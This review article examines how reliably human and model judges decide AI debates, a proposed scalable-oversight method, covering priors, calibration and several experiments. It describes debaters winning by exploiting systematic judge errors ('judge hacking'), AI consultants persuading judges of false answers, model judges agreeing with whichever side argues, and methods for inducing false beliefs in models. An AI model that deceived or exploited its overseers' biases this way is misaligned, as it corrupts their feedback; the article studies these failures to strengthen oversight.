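# Judge Reliability in AI Debate: Priors, Biases and Expertise of Human and Model Judges

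## What a judge does in a debate and what counts as a reliable verdict

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot settle alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who is a person or a less capable AI model, reads the arguments and picks a winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposed the method to address a weakness in training by human feedback. In this training, people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell a true answer from a false one, the model learns only to sound truthful. This is an example of scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate feedback to a system that is more knowledgeable or capable than the person supervising it.

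In a debate, the same limited judge still makes the decision but has different information to base it on, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Debate works only if the arguments lead the judge to side with the truth more often.

### From question to verdict

In the simplest version, both debaters receive a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names the winner. The game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins, even though neither of them has mentioned beaches or the weather. The idea is that a strong debater would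 have chosen the most promising objection, so its failure is evidence that other objections would have failed too.

Experiments differ considerably in what the judge sees. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used hard reading-comprehension questions about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. This information asymmetry stood in for the superior ability of future systems. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of certified quotation, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid the story from the judge, but they used AI debaters and told judges to trust only quotations that a tool had matched to the text. By contrast, in *Humans Correct Their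 Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had a strong model argue about scientific and technological developments that few lay people know, before judges who were either non-experts or weaker models. The debaters had no secret source.

Someone who wants the answer to a question can use a debate's verdict directly and accept the winning debater's answer. A more ambitious use of the verdict is as a training reward. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, gives the example of a judge who ends up 75% confident in answer A, so debater A receives a small positive reward and debater B a small negative one. Over many debates, the systems learn to do whatever wins. In the original proposal, a trained system can then state its answer without a debate.

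Human judges are slow and expensive, so Irving and colleagues expected a model trained to predict human verdicts to decide most of the debates. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) also assume a simulated human judge in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe. A simulated judge adds a second source of error because it can misrepresent the people it imitates. Most experiments so far hold the debaters fixed and measure whether the judge's verdicts are correct. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) describe this measure as a proxy for how useful the verdicts would be in training.

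### Why refuting a lie depends on the judge

Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, honesty is the best strategy, and training a system to win also trains it to tell the truth. The claim depends partly on the debaters, since one of them has to find the flaw in a false argument, but a refutation wins only if the judge recognises it.

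The theoretical case for debate builds in a judge who does not miss it. Irving and colleagues replace the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its workload grows manageably with the size of the question q. Working alone, H can answer only fairly easy questions. If one debater supplies a piece of evidence x, H can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. With an opponent, Alice wins when some x survives every possible reply y:

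∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

A longer debate has more rounds of claim and reply. With perfect play and polynomially many statements, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

Their example of counting primes shows what the judge does. Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number, and how many of them fall in each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one half must be false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and so on until a single number remains. The judge, who could never have done the full count, only has to check some sums and test one number for primality. The debate forces a liar towards that last check, so the liar can win if the judge predictably gets it wrong.

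Human judges may well get such checks wrong, as Irving and colleagues acknowledge in the 2018 paper. People show belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion instead of by its logic. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's rebuttal may need premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. In a long or technical debate, a judge might also follow each step but lose track of the whole argument. Irving and colleagues can accept a judge who ends up admitting ignorance, but they write that successful lies could be disastrous.

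### From an assumption to a set of experiments

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) treats this as an empirical question about people and describes debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who adjusts when someone points out the bias could reach better conclusions than they would alone, while one who readily accepts misleading evidence for a favoured view could reach worse ones. Debaters would learn to supply that evidence. This suggests a threshold of ability above which debate helps and below which it fails. Irving and Askell call the threshold an intuition and note that it may differ widely between questions.

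Irving and Askell posed seven questions for social scientists. How well do people judge without training? Can researchers identify good judges? Is a good judge in one subject also good in another? Does training help? Which kinds of question do people answer best? Which restrictions on the arguments make judging easier? How should several judges combine their views? They stressed that judging ability is different from knowledge. Expertise often fails to carry over to a new field, but skill in evaluating arguments might. They hoped for "superjudges", like the amateur forecasters who consistently beat professionals at predicting world events.

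"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019) proposed using people as both the debaters and the judge, because language models could not yet sustain a real debate. It called for tasks where the experimenters know the true answer but the judge does not, the false answer is plausible, and the judge can check at least some facts. A debate about a hidden coin flip would not be useful, because the judge could not check any of the debaters' claims. The experiments should also remove cues such as tone of voice, which might give away a human liar but not an AI.

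Irving and Askell's informal trials show how a judge can fail without any deep bias. In one debate on theoretical computer science, the lay judge picked the liar because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the mistake. In a later trial, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the truthful side. They were also asked how confident they were before and after reading the debate, a practice that matters for what follows. Irving and Askell do not offer the transcripts of these trials as data.

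Their appeal is still current. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal for cognitive scientists, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that one of the field's open questions is what human feedback actually measures. They complain that developers have rarely applied the long literature on human judgment to it.

### What to compare a debate with

If judges reach the right answer in 80% of debates, that figure means little unless we know how accurate they would have been without debate. Researchers have used two main comparisons.

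In direct answering, the judge sees the question and the candidate answers but hears no argument. Comparing debate with this baseline avoids crediting the debate with what the judge already knew. In consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced, the judge questions a single AI or human expert who argues for one answer. That answer is assigned at random, so it is wrong half the time. Comparing debate with consultancy isolates the value of an opponent. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits so that judges had about as much to read per round in consultancy as in debate.

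| Judges and debaters | Direct answering | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human judges, human debaters | not run | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues: human judges, AI debaters | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues: model judges, AI debaters | 48% | 54% | 76% |

All three rows come from tests on stories the judge could not read. The missing baseline hardly matters in the first row, because the judges had almost nothing to go on beforehand and began 91% of debates with between 45% and 55% confidence in either answer. It matters much more when the judge can see everything the debaters see. Kenton and colleagues tested model judges on mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge with no hidden text, and found that debate beat consultancy but had little or no advantage over direct answering. With hidden text, debate beat direct answering for all but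 the weakest judge. Some of the gain in the table therefore probably comes from debaters supplying evidence the judge lacked. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) make the same argument in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

Beating consultancy is the easier test because the experimenters assign half the consultants the wrong answer, so a judge who believes every consultant scores exactly 50%. Michael and colleagues chose this design deliberately, as a worst case of what human feedback might reward. Kenton and colleagues call it a weak baseline for the same reason, and they also ran open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it chooses. Their consultant chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, so a judge who always deferred to it would have scored well. But judges were about as convinced by a consultant that had chosen wrongly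 as by one that had chosen rightly. When the stronger model faced an opponent, judges caught its wrong choices much more often, though they were somewhat less accurate when it was right.

Random assignment also hides a problem likely to matter outside the laboratory. People using an AI system usually know that it is right most of the time, and often see its answer before judging it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that the 50/50 design gives equal statistical power for right and wrong consultants but cannot show how much this knowledge biases people towards the AI's answer. This gap matters because one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer has the structure of consultancy, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes.

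Another approach is to record each judge's view before the debate and measure the change. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that human accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate. Carro and colleagues found a rise from 41.3% to 57.6%, and no improvement with consultancy. Studies should report both the starting and final accuracy. The gain Carro and colleagues found is more than twice as large, but the first nine points or so only bring the judges up to the accuracy of a coin flip.

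Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that experiments of this kind do not carry over to other methods of oversight. They propose instead measuring how much better a system scores by telling the truth than by deceiving, which is closer to what a training reward has to achieve.

### Accuracy, calibration and the Brier score

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match an independently established correct answer, called the ground truth. It is the natural measure when the two answers are equally likely to be right. Otherwise it can overstate a judge's skill, since a judge who approves everything a 90%-accurate model proposes will also be 90% accurate. Elasky and colleagues therefore score their judges separately on correct and incorrect proposals and average the two results. They also argue that accepting a bad answer does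 more harm in training than rejecting a good one, because it reinforces flawed reasoning, while a wrong rejection only withholds a reward.

Accuracy also doesn't reflect confidence, so a judge who gives the correct answer a 51% probability counts the same as one who gives it 99%. Calibration measures how well confidence matches success. A well-calibrated judge is right in about 75 of every 100 cases where the judge reports 75% confidence. Calibration alone doesn't make a judge useful, because on evenly balanced questions a judge who always answers "50%" is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which answer is correct.

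The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average of (1 − p)² over all questions, where p is the probability the judge gave to the true answer, so lower scores are better. A judge who gives the true answer 75% scores 0.0625 on that question, one who gives it 25% scores 0.5625, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Michael and colleagues instead used a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily, and deducted a small amount for each extra round. Apart from that deduction, judges do best on average under either rule by reporting what they believe.

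Khan and colleagues found that human judges had lower Brier scores in debate than in consultancy, and that the debate judges were somewhat under-confident. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study were fairly well calibrated on debates overall but overconfident when they were most certain, which is worse than under-confidence if people act only on confident verdicts. Bowman, who worked on that study, wanted judges to stay at 50-50 unless one side had made a fully satisfactory case. He reported that even after months of practice, judges confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions.

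### Random and systematic error

Two judges with the same accuracy can have very different effects on a system trained to please them. Suppose both are right 80% of the time. One makes mistakes at random, so an honest debater wins 80% of debates on every subject, and honesty is always the best strategy. The other is always right on four subjects and always wrong on a fifth. Debaters trained on that judge's verdicts will learn to argue for falsehoods on the fifth subject, and more training will reinforce this.

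Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training, so they worry only about systematic error, which pushes verdicts in the same direction each time. Judge hacking is winning by exploiting systematic error instead of by being right. For someone who relies on a single verdict, though, a random error does as much harm as a systematic one.

A small experiment in the 2018 paper shows the pattern with no human involved. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing them. The errors that remained were more systematic than those on random pixels, which were scattered fairly widely over the digits. The lies that succeeded in debate clustered on 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass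 off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that let debaters reveal only non-zero pixels, so the honest debater could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

Recchia and colleagues identify two likely sources of such error in people. Confirmation bias leads them to favour information that fits what they already believe, and automation bias leads them to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Bowman raises the possibility that people also have blind spots, mistakes they keep making despite any amount of training or correction, but said in 2023 that there was no great evidence either way.

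Systematic error is easiest to measure on questions with known answers, where it is probably least worrying. Buhl and colleagues suggest checking human verdicts on such questions in fields like mathematics, but concede that the results may not carry over to questions nobody can verify. They also leave open how low the error would have to be.

### A simple model of a verdict

A short formula helps to keep the different influences on a judge apart. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to real judges:

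**posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio of the evidence)^w × presentation factor**

The odds are the probability of the true answer divided by the probability of its rival. The prior odds are the judge's odds before the debate, and the posterior odds are the judge's odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the true answer is right, divided by its probability if the rival is right. The exponent w is the weight the judge gives that evidence, where 1 is full weight and 0 is none. The presentation factor is the effect of any aspects of the delivery that have no bearing on the truth, and it equals 1 when they have no effect. When w and the presentation factor are both 1, the formula is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence.

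Suppose a judge gives the true answer a 20% chance (odds of 0.25) before a debate whose evidence favours the truth by 6 to 1.

| Judge | Posterior odds | Probability given to the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs the evidence fully (w = 1) | 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 | 60% |
| Gives it half weight (w = 0.5) | 0.25 × 2.45 = 0.61 | 38% |
| Weighs it fully, but the rival's smoother delivery counts by a factor of 1/1.5 | 0.25 × 6 ÷ 1.5 = 1 | 50% |

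The first judge switches to the correct answer. The second moves a long way towards the correct answer but still picks the wrong one; with this prior and this evidence, the verdict is correct only if w exceeds about 0.77. The third ends up at even odds, only because of the polish of the other side's speeches.

Each kind of bias affects a particular term. Mistaken beliefs about the subject lower the prior odds, and so does knowing that a usually reliable AI favours the wrong answer. Motivated reasoning and confirmation bias make w smaller for unwelcome evidence than for welcome evidence, and automation bias makes it smaller for evidence against the machine. A judge without the knowledge to check an argument cannot tell strong evidence from weak, which also pushes w towards 0. If the debate never brings out the decisive fact, the likelihood ratio stays close to 1. Preferences for the longer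 argument, the more confident speaker, the last word or a model's own style of writing belong in the presentation factor.

An experimenter cannot tell from a single verdict which term went wrong. A judge who weighed the evidence perfectly but began at 9% instead of 20% would give the same 38% as the second judge, and so would one who began at 20%, weighed the evidence perfectly and was swayed by delivery by a factor of about 2.4. To tell these judges apart, the experimenter has to know what they believed at the start.

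## How prior beliefs shape verdicts

Most judges come to a debate with some view of its subject. Someone deciding whether homemade masks filter as well as surgical ones has already heard a good deal about masks, and what they think will affect their verdict. Often it should, because Bayes' theorem includes a term for prior belief, and a judge who ignored well-founded background knowledge would be easy to fool. A prior does harm when it is wrong and the debate cannot change it.

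### Reasonable priors and stubborn ones

Suppose again that the evidence in a debate favours the true answer by 6 to 1, and that judges give it full weight. A judge who began by giving the true answer a 60% chance ends at 90%. A judge who began at 5% ends at 24% and still picks the wrong answer, even though both treated the evidence the same way. A second, independent debate with equally strong evidence would bring the more sceptical judge to 65%.

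A judge who also begins at 5% but gives unwelcome evidence no weight will stay at 5% however many debates they read. After one debate, this judge and the open-minded one have both given the wrong verdict, so we can distinguish them only by how far each moved from 5%, not by how many verdicts they got right.

Stubbornness is harder to distinguish from reasonable suspicion in a real debate, because judges usually cannot check what the debaters assert. If a debater cites a study that contradicts everything a judge has learned about vaccines, the judge may reasonably suspect that the debater has misread it or made it up. Background knowledge then rationally lowers the weight the judge gives the evidence, as well as setting the starting odds. But a judge with false background beliefs can reason in the same way and reject a genuine study. An experimenter who watches a judge dismiss a good argument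 therefore can't easily tell whether the judge is being stubborn or reasoning sensibly from a false premise.

A judge whose general view is correct can still be wrong about a particular question. In an example from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, someone who correctly believes that masks protect against COVID-19 may misjudge the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Experiments on prior belief therefore have to measure both the judge's general outlook and their answer to the specific question under debate.

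### Why experimenters ask before the debate

The direct-answering baseline measures judges' average accuracy without a debate. If 60% of judges are right both with and without one, nobody may have changed their mind, or a fifth of the judges may have switched to the right answer while another fifth switched away from it. Those would be very different protocols for training an AI system. Recording each judge's answer and confidence before the debate lets the experimenter count the switches in each direction.

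Carro and colleagues sort judges by their general belief about a topic to control who is judging. They call those with the true belief "grounded" and those with the false one "erroneous", and keep the two groups roughly equal in size. If most judges already held the true belief, the debate would have few mistakes to correct and would look useless.

Asking judges for an initial answer may make their priors look harder to change than they are, because people who have just committed to an answer may be more reluctant to change it. Neither of the two main studies included judges who gave no initial answer, so the size of this effect is unknown.

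### Mainstream and sceptical judges on COVID-19

To find judges with strong, opposing beliefs, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for recruiting paid participants, and selected 68. Of these, 34 held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and 34 were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

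The judges assessed 121 claims from a dataset that experts had labelled true or false by checking the claims against journal articles. Each judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. They then went through three rounds with either two AI debaters or a single AI consultant, and could ask questions between rounds. OpenAI's GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant. It could support its assigned side by citing web pages from a collection that deliberately included misinformation. After the three rounds, the judges answered again. Quality checks left 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

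| Judges | Protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Switched to the right answer | Abandoned the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 15.5% | 8.6% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 19.9% | 14.9% |

The last two columns are shares of all sessions, and most of their entries follow by arithmetic from the published totals.

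Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for mainstream judges, who already trusted the science, and for sceptics. The improvements given in the abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are the gaps between final accuracy in debate and final accuracy in consultancy. For mainstream judges, 6.9 of the 15.2 points come from improvement in debate, 7.5 from a decline in consultancy, and 0.8 from a difference that existed before anyone read an argument. For sceptics, 2.7 of the 4.7 points were there at the start. The main text gives a p-value of 0.2 for the sceptics' gap, which is not significant, but a figure caption puts it below 0.01.

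Among mainstream judges, debate and consultancy corrected wrong answers equally often, in about 15% of sessions, but switches from a right answer to a wrong one were nearly three times as common in consultancy. Debate's advantage over a single adviser therefore came from protecting correct beliefs, with no sign that it was better at overturning false ones. Among sceptics, the pattern of switches did not differ significantly between the two protocols.

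Consultancy hurt mainstream judges but not sceptics, who were harder to talk out of their initial answers. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement with a consultant often triggers resistance, but their counts suggest that judges in both groups gave way quite readily. When the consultant argued against a judge's initial answer, mainstream judges switched in about 66% of sessions and sceptics in about 52%. The gap was widest when the judge had been right and the consultant was wrong. In those sessions, sceptics kept 61% of their correct answers and mainstream judges kept 40%. The sceptics' resistance helped them here, but it would count against them if the consultant were usually right.

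A statistical model that allowed for repeated judgments by the same person gave results in the same direction. Mainstream judges' odds of being right were 0.70 times the sceptics' in consultancy and 1.10 times in debate. Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate may even out the two groups' performance, but the difference between protocols was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

### Confidence, calibration and some problems with the comparison

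Judges who felt sure of a wrong answer were harder to correct. Debate corrected 61.5% of initially wrong answers held with low confidence, half of those held with moderate confidence and a third of those held strongly. These figures do not prove bias, because even a perfectly rational judge would need stronger evidence to overturn a stronger prior and so would show some such pattern. Among strongly held wrong answers, consultancy corrected a larger share than debate did (41.9% against 33.3%), though the difference was not significant. Debate was clearly better at preserving right answers at every level of confidence.

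The judges' Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, so the judges did slightly worse than that before debate and slightly better after it. The confidence scale may partly explain the poor scores, because some judges reported less than 50% confidence in an answer they had just chosen, which makes no sense as a probability when there are only two options. Even after debate, judges who were more than 80% confident were right less often than they expected.

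The debate sessions came after the consultancy sessions, and Rahman and colleagues chose 51 of the 68 judges to continue, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. By then, these judges had also completed between six and seven consultancy tasks on average. Some of debate's lead over consultancy may therefore reflect better or more practised judges. The 7-point gain is more reliable because it compares each judge with the same judge a few minutes earlier, though the selected judges may have been unusually willing to learn from an argument.

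Treating this as a test of prior belief is also a problem, because the two groups disagreed about the origin of the virus and the value of vaccines but had similar starting scores on the specific claims, at 64.2% and 62.0% in the debate sessions. The sceptics' general outlook evidently did not lead them to many more wrong answers, so the debates had little error of that kind to correct. The study does show that people with unpopular views about COVID-19 can learn from a debate about it as well as anyone else, which was not obvious beforehand.

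The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of claims about climate change. Across the two subjects, it reports that debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 points.

### Weak beliefs about unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues took the opposite approach in a study released in October 2026. They looked for subjects on which people have only weak opinions, reasoning that confirmation bias depends on how familiar a subject is. Their ten topics include supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion, quantum computers, images of black holes and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Each topic has one true and one false general statement, plus ten narrower questions with a true and a false answer, making 100 claims in all.

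Each false answer in this study was written to follow from a false general belief. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also believe that the United States spent the 1970s on exploratory research into supersonic airliners and then gave up. The true answer is that it banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. People's general beliefs predicted their specific answers loosely, with the two matching about 67% of the time.

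Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of at most 100 words each. Each participant judged only one debate or consultancy. This avoids the practice and selection problems of the COVID-19 study, but the groups are small.

| Protocol | Judges | Number | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Grounded | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | Erroneous | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
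| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | Grounded | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | Erroneous | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the debate condition, 19 judges switched to the true answer and 4 switched away from it, a statistically significant difference (p = .028 after correction for the number of tests). Most of those who switched held the false general belief; 13 of them switched to the true answer and 2 switched away from it. Neither this group's gain nor that of the other judges was significant on its own. After the debate, more than half of the judges with the false belief still chose the false answer.

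In consultancy, 16 people switched to the truth and 18 switched away from it. Those corrected made up 20.0% of all participants, compared with 20.7% in debate. A lone adviser thus corrected about as many wrong answers as a debate did, but also led many people to abandon right ones. The same pattern appeared among the mainstream judges of COVID-19 claims, with different people, subjects and debaters. Even so, average confidence rose more in consultancy, by 16 points (from 57 to 73), compared with about 10 points in debate.

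The 16-point gain in accuracy probably overstates the effect of debate, because the debate group happened to start very low. Before anyone had read anything, its erroneous judges were right only 20% of the time, against 37.5% for the erroneous judges in consultancy. When people are partly guessing, a group with an unusually low first score will tend to do better the second time even if the debate has no effect. Other participants, who read the same kind of debate before discussing it in groups, started near 50% and gained 11 and 4 points from the debate itself, but neither gain was significant. The debate group's final score of 57.6% is also not far from chance, since 92 people guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Still, the direction of the effect is consistent across these groups.

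Two features of the materials could have biased the result in either direction. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue consistently from its assigned general belief, so the dishonest side in the supersonic debate had to argue that reliable supersonic flight did not exist, while its opponent could cite Concorde. A dishonest debater free to choose would probably pick a position that is easier to defend. On the other hand, the researchers wrote the statements themselves and had no domain experts check them. On bioprinting, the "true" general belief is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. A well-informed judge might dispute that and be marked wrong.

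### Whether a correction carries over

A debate that changes someone's general beliefs about supersonic flight should also change their answers to other questions about it. Carro and colleagues tested this with 89 more people, who each answered a question, read the debate on it, and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, a judge who had read about American policy in the 1970s might then have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight that showed supersonic travel to be unworkable.

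Accuracy was 50.6% on the original question before the debate and 58.4% on the new question afterwards. Judges who answered the question they had read about scored almost the same, at 57.6%, and Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related subtopics. The evidence for this is weak, because the 58.4% did not differ significantly from chance and the margin of error on the comparison between the two conditions runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better. That range is as compatible with a complete failure to transfer as with complete success. Grounded judges did slightly worse on the new question (70.7%) than on the original one (73.2%), so all of the apparent gain came from erroneous judges, who rose from 31.3% to 47.9%.

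The test is worth repeating on a larger scale because judges answering a new question have no earlier answer to defend, which addresses the concern about commitment. A larger test would also help show whether people change their beliefs after a debate or only learn the answer to one question.

Carro and colleagues also found that less confident judges gained around 4 points more than confident ones, wherever the researchers drew the line between low and high confidence, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The result agrees with the COVID-19 study, where weakly held mistakes were easier to correct, and with what one would expect of people who use their priors sensibly.

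### Giving a model a false belief

Experiments on model judges have to begin differently, because the answer is usually already in a language model's training data. Without special instructions, the five commercial models that Carro and colleagues used as judges answered between 85% and 93% of the questions correctly before the debate. To study the correction of false beliefs, the researchers first had to induce false beliefs in the models. There is no agreed definition of a belief in a language model, or agreed best way to induce one, so they tried several methods.

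The simplest way to give a model judge a prior belief is through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The prompt tells the model that it is a judge with a particular belief about the topic and should respond "authentically from this perspective". A second method adds a persona, here a set of demographic attributes such as religion, race and political affiliation.

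The third method, which the researchers call persona capping, changes the model's internal activity directly and so needs a model whose workings are open to inspection. It belongs to a family of techniques known as activation steering. At each layer, a language model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers, h. Carro and colleagues had the model answer 50 questions on scientific themes while playing a character, such as an astronomer or a science sceptic with a lifelong fear of flying. They averaged the internal states behind those answers, subtracted the average for the model's ordinary assistant character, and scaled the result to get a direction v that stands for the character. While the model was judging, they then applied this rule at eight successive layers:

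h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the model's state points in the direction of the character. If it is at least the threshold τ, the minimum is zero and the state doesn't change. If it is below τ, the rule adds just enough of v to raise it to τ.

Capping did not work well by itself. Across three small open models, it produced the intended answer before the debate only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the system prompt and 79% for all three methods together. When the researchers used it to induce false beliefs in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the models still gave the true answer nearly two-thirds of the time. In Gemma-3-4B, it damaged knowledge that the researchers wanted to keep, lowering accuracy below the normal 72% even with a "grounded" character. These weak results are not very surprising, since a fear of flying differs from a belief that supersonic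 aircraft do not exist.

System prompts influenced the commercial models more strongly. Across the experiments that used a prompt, the models' specific answers matched the induced general belief 87% of the time, while people's answers matched their own general beliefs 67% of the time. A model judge with an induced belief is therefore more consistent than the human it stands in for, and it starts much further from the truth when that belief is false.

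### Debates that strengthened the error

The table shows what happened when the commercial models read the debates. Each cell gives accuracy before and after.

| Judge | No induced belief | True belief induced | False belief induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
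| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

With no induced belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, though the drop narrowly missed significance (p = .068).

The results in the right-hand column are more troubling. GPT-5.2 with a false belief switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14% of cases and from incorrect to correct in 3%, so it became less accurate after debates in which one side was telling the truth. Claude Sonnet 4 moved the same way, but the change was smaller and not significant. On a related question that was not debated, Claude's accuracy fell from 14.7% to 5.6% with a false belief and rose from 88.9% to 96.5% with a true one. These shifts were significant only before correction for multiple tests. They nearly cancel out in the average, which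 went from 51.8% to 51.0%, so an experimenter who looked only at the average would have concluded that debate had no effect on Claude.

The debate format may have made it easy for a model to stay in character, because every debate included an advocate who reasoned from the belief in the judge's prompt, and the model could adopt that advocate's case. Claude's behaviour in consultancy fits this account. Half the judges with a false belief heard only the case for the truth, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 21%, while the accuracy of judges with a true belief fell from 92% to 75%. When only one side was argued, Claude tended to agree with it. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a report on experiments with code, logic and mathematics, likewise found much more false agreement in full consultancy than in debate.

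Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best counterexample. Its improvement across all judgments was highly significant, and debate misled it in under 4% of cases. But when it started with a false belief, debate corrected it 20% of the time, leaving it wrong in the other 80%.

Debate did not significantly help any of the small open models, with or without an induced belief. With no induced belief, it lowered Gemma's accuracy from 72.3% to 47.5%. Much of this had little to do with belief, because these models strongly favoured whichever argument came first. Llama with no induced belief was right 83% of the time when the true argument came first and 42% when it came second. Qwen differed in that its accuracy fell in both orders. With a false belief induced by the system prompt, its accuracy dropped from 44.7% to 21.9% when the true argument came first and to 5.1% when it came second. With all three methods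 of inducing the belief combined, its accuracy fell from 30.7% to 4.1% and it never switched from a false answer to a true one, while its average confidence rose from 93 to 98.

### Why other persona judges did better

These results seem to conflict with the second half of the COVID-19 study, in which Rahman and colleagues replaced the human judges with GPT-4o. They gave the model a real participant's age, politics, education and other attributes, along with that person's answers to 13 questions about the pandemic. These persona judges reached 78.5% accuracy when the debaters knew the persona and could tailor their arguments to it, and 77.3% when they did not. Human judges reached 70.1%, GPT-4o without a persona 69.8%, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%.

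The main text gives no starting accuracy for the persona judges, so their final score of 78.5% can't be read as a gain from debate, as the human result can. The personas may also not be the reason these judges beat plain GPT-4o. Their prompts also had stricter rules about evidence, with instructions to treat a point as verified only if it came with a source and to watch for debaters who repeated themselves. The debaters in those sessions had different rules of evidence too. Any of these changes could have raised accuracy without the model taking on anyone's beliefs.

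There is some reason to doubt that the model took on the beliefs of the people its personas represented. In debates, persona judges gave the same verdict as the corresponding person 66.1% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o without a persona (67.9%). Two judges who were right 70% and 78% of the time, and whose mistakes were unrelated, would agree on about 61% of claims. In consultancy, however, adding the persona raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

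The wording of the instructions probably explains much of the contrast between the two studies. Rahman and colleagues' prompts described a person and then asked the model to be analytical and objective and to help determine the truth. A model could follow them by briefly considering the persona and then assessing the evidence as it normally would. Carro and colleagues told their judges to respond from the assigned belief, to consider only that belief and the debate, and to ignore their general knowledge, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. People who hold mistaken beliefs have not been instructed to keep them. The researchers acknowledge that a model may find the prompt contradictory, and that some of the results may show how it handles the contradiction instead of how it revises beliefs. That would explain why identical prompts pushed GPT-5.2 and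 Gemini 2.5 Pro in opposite directions.

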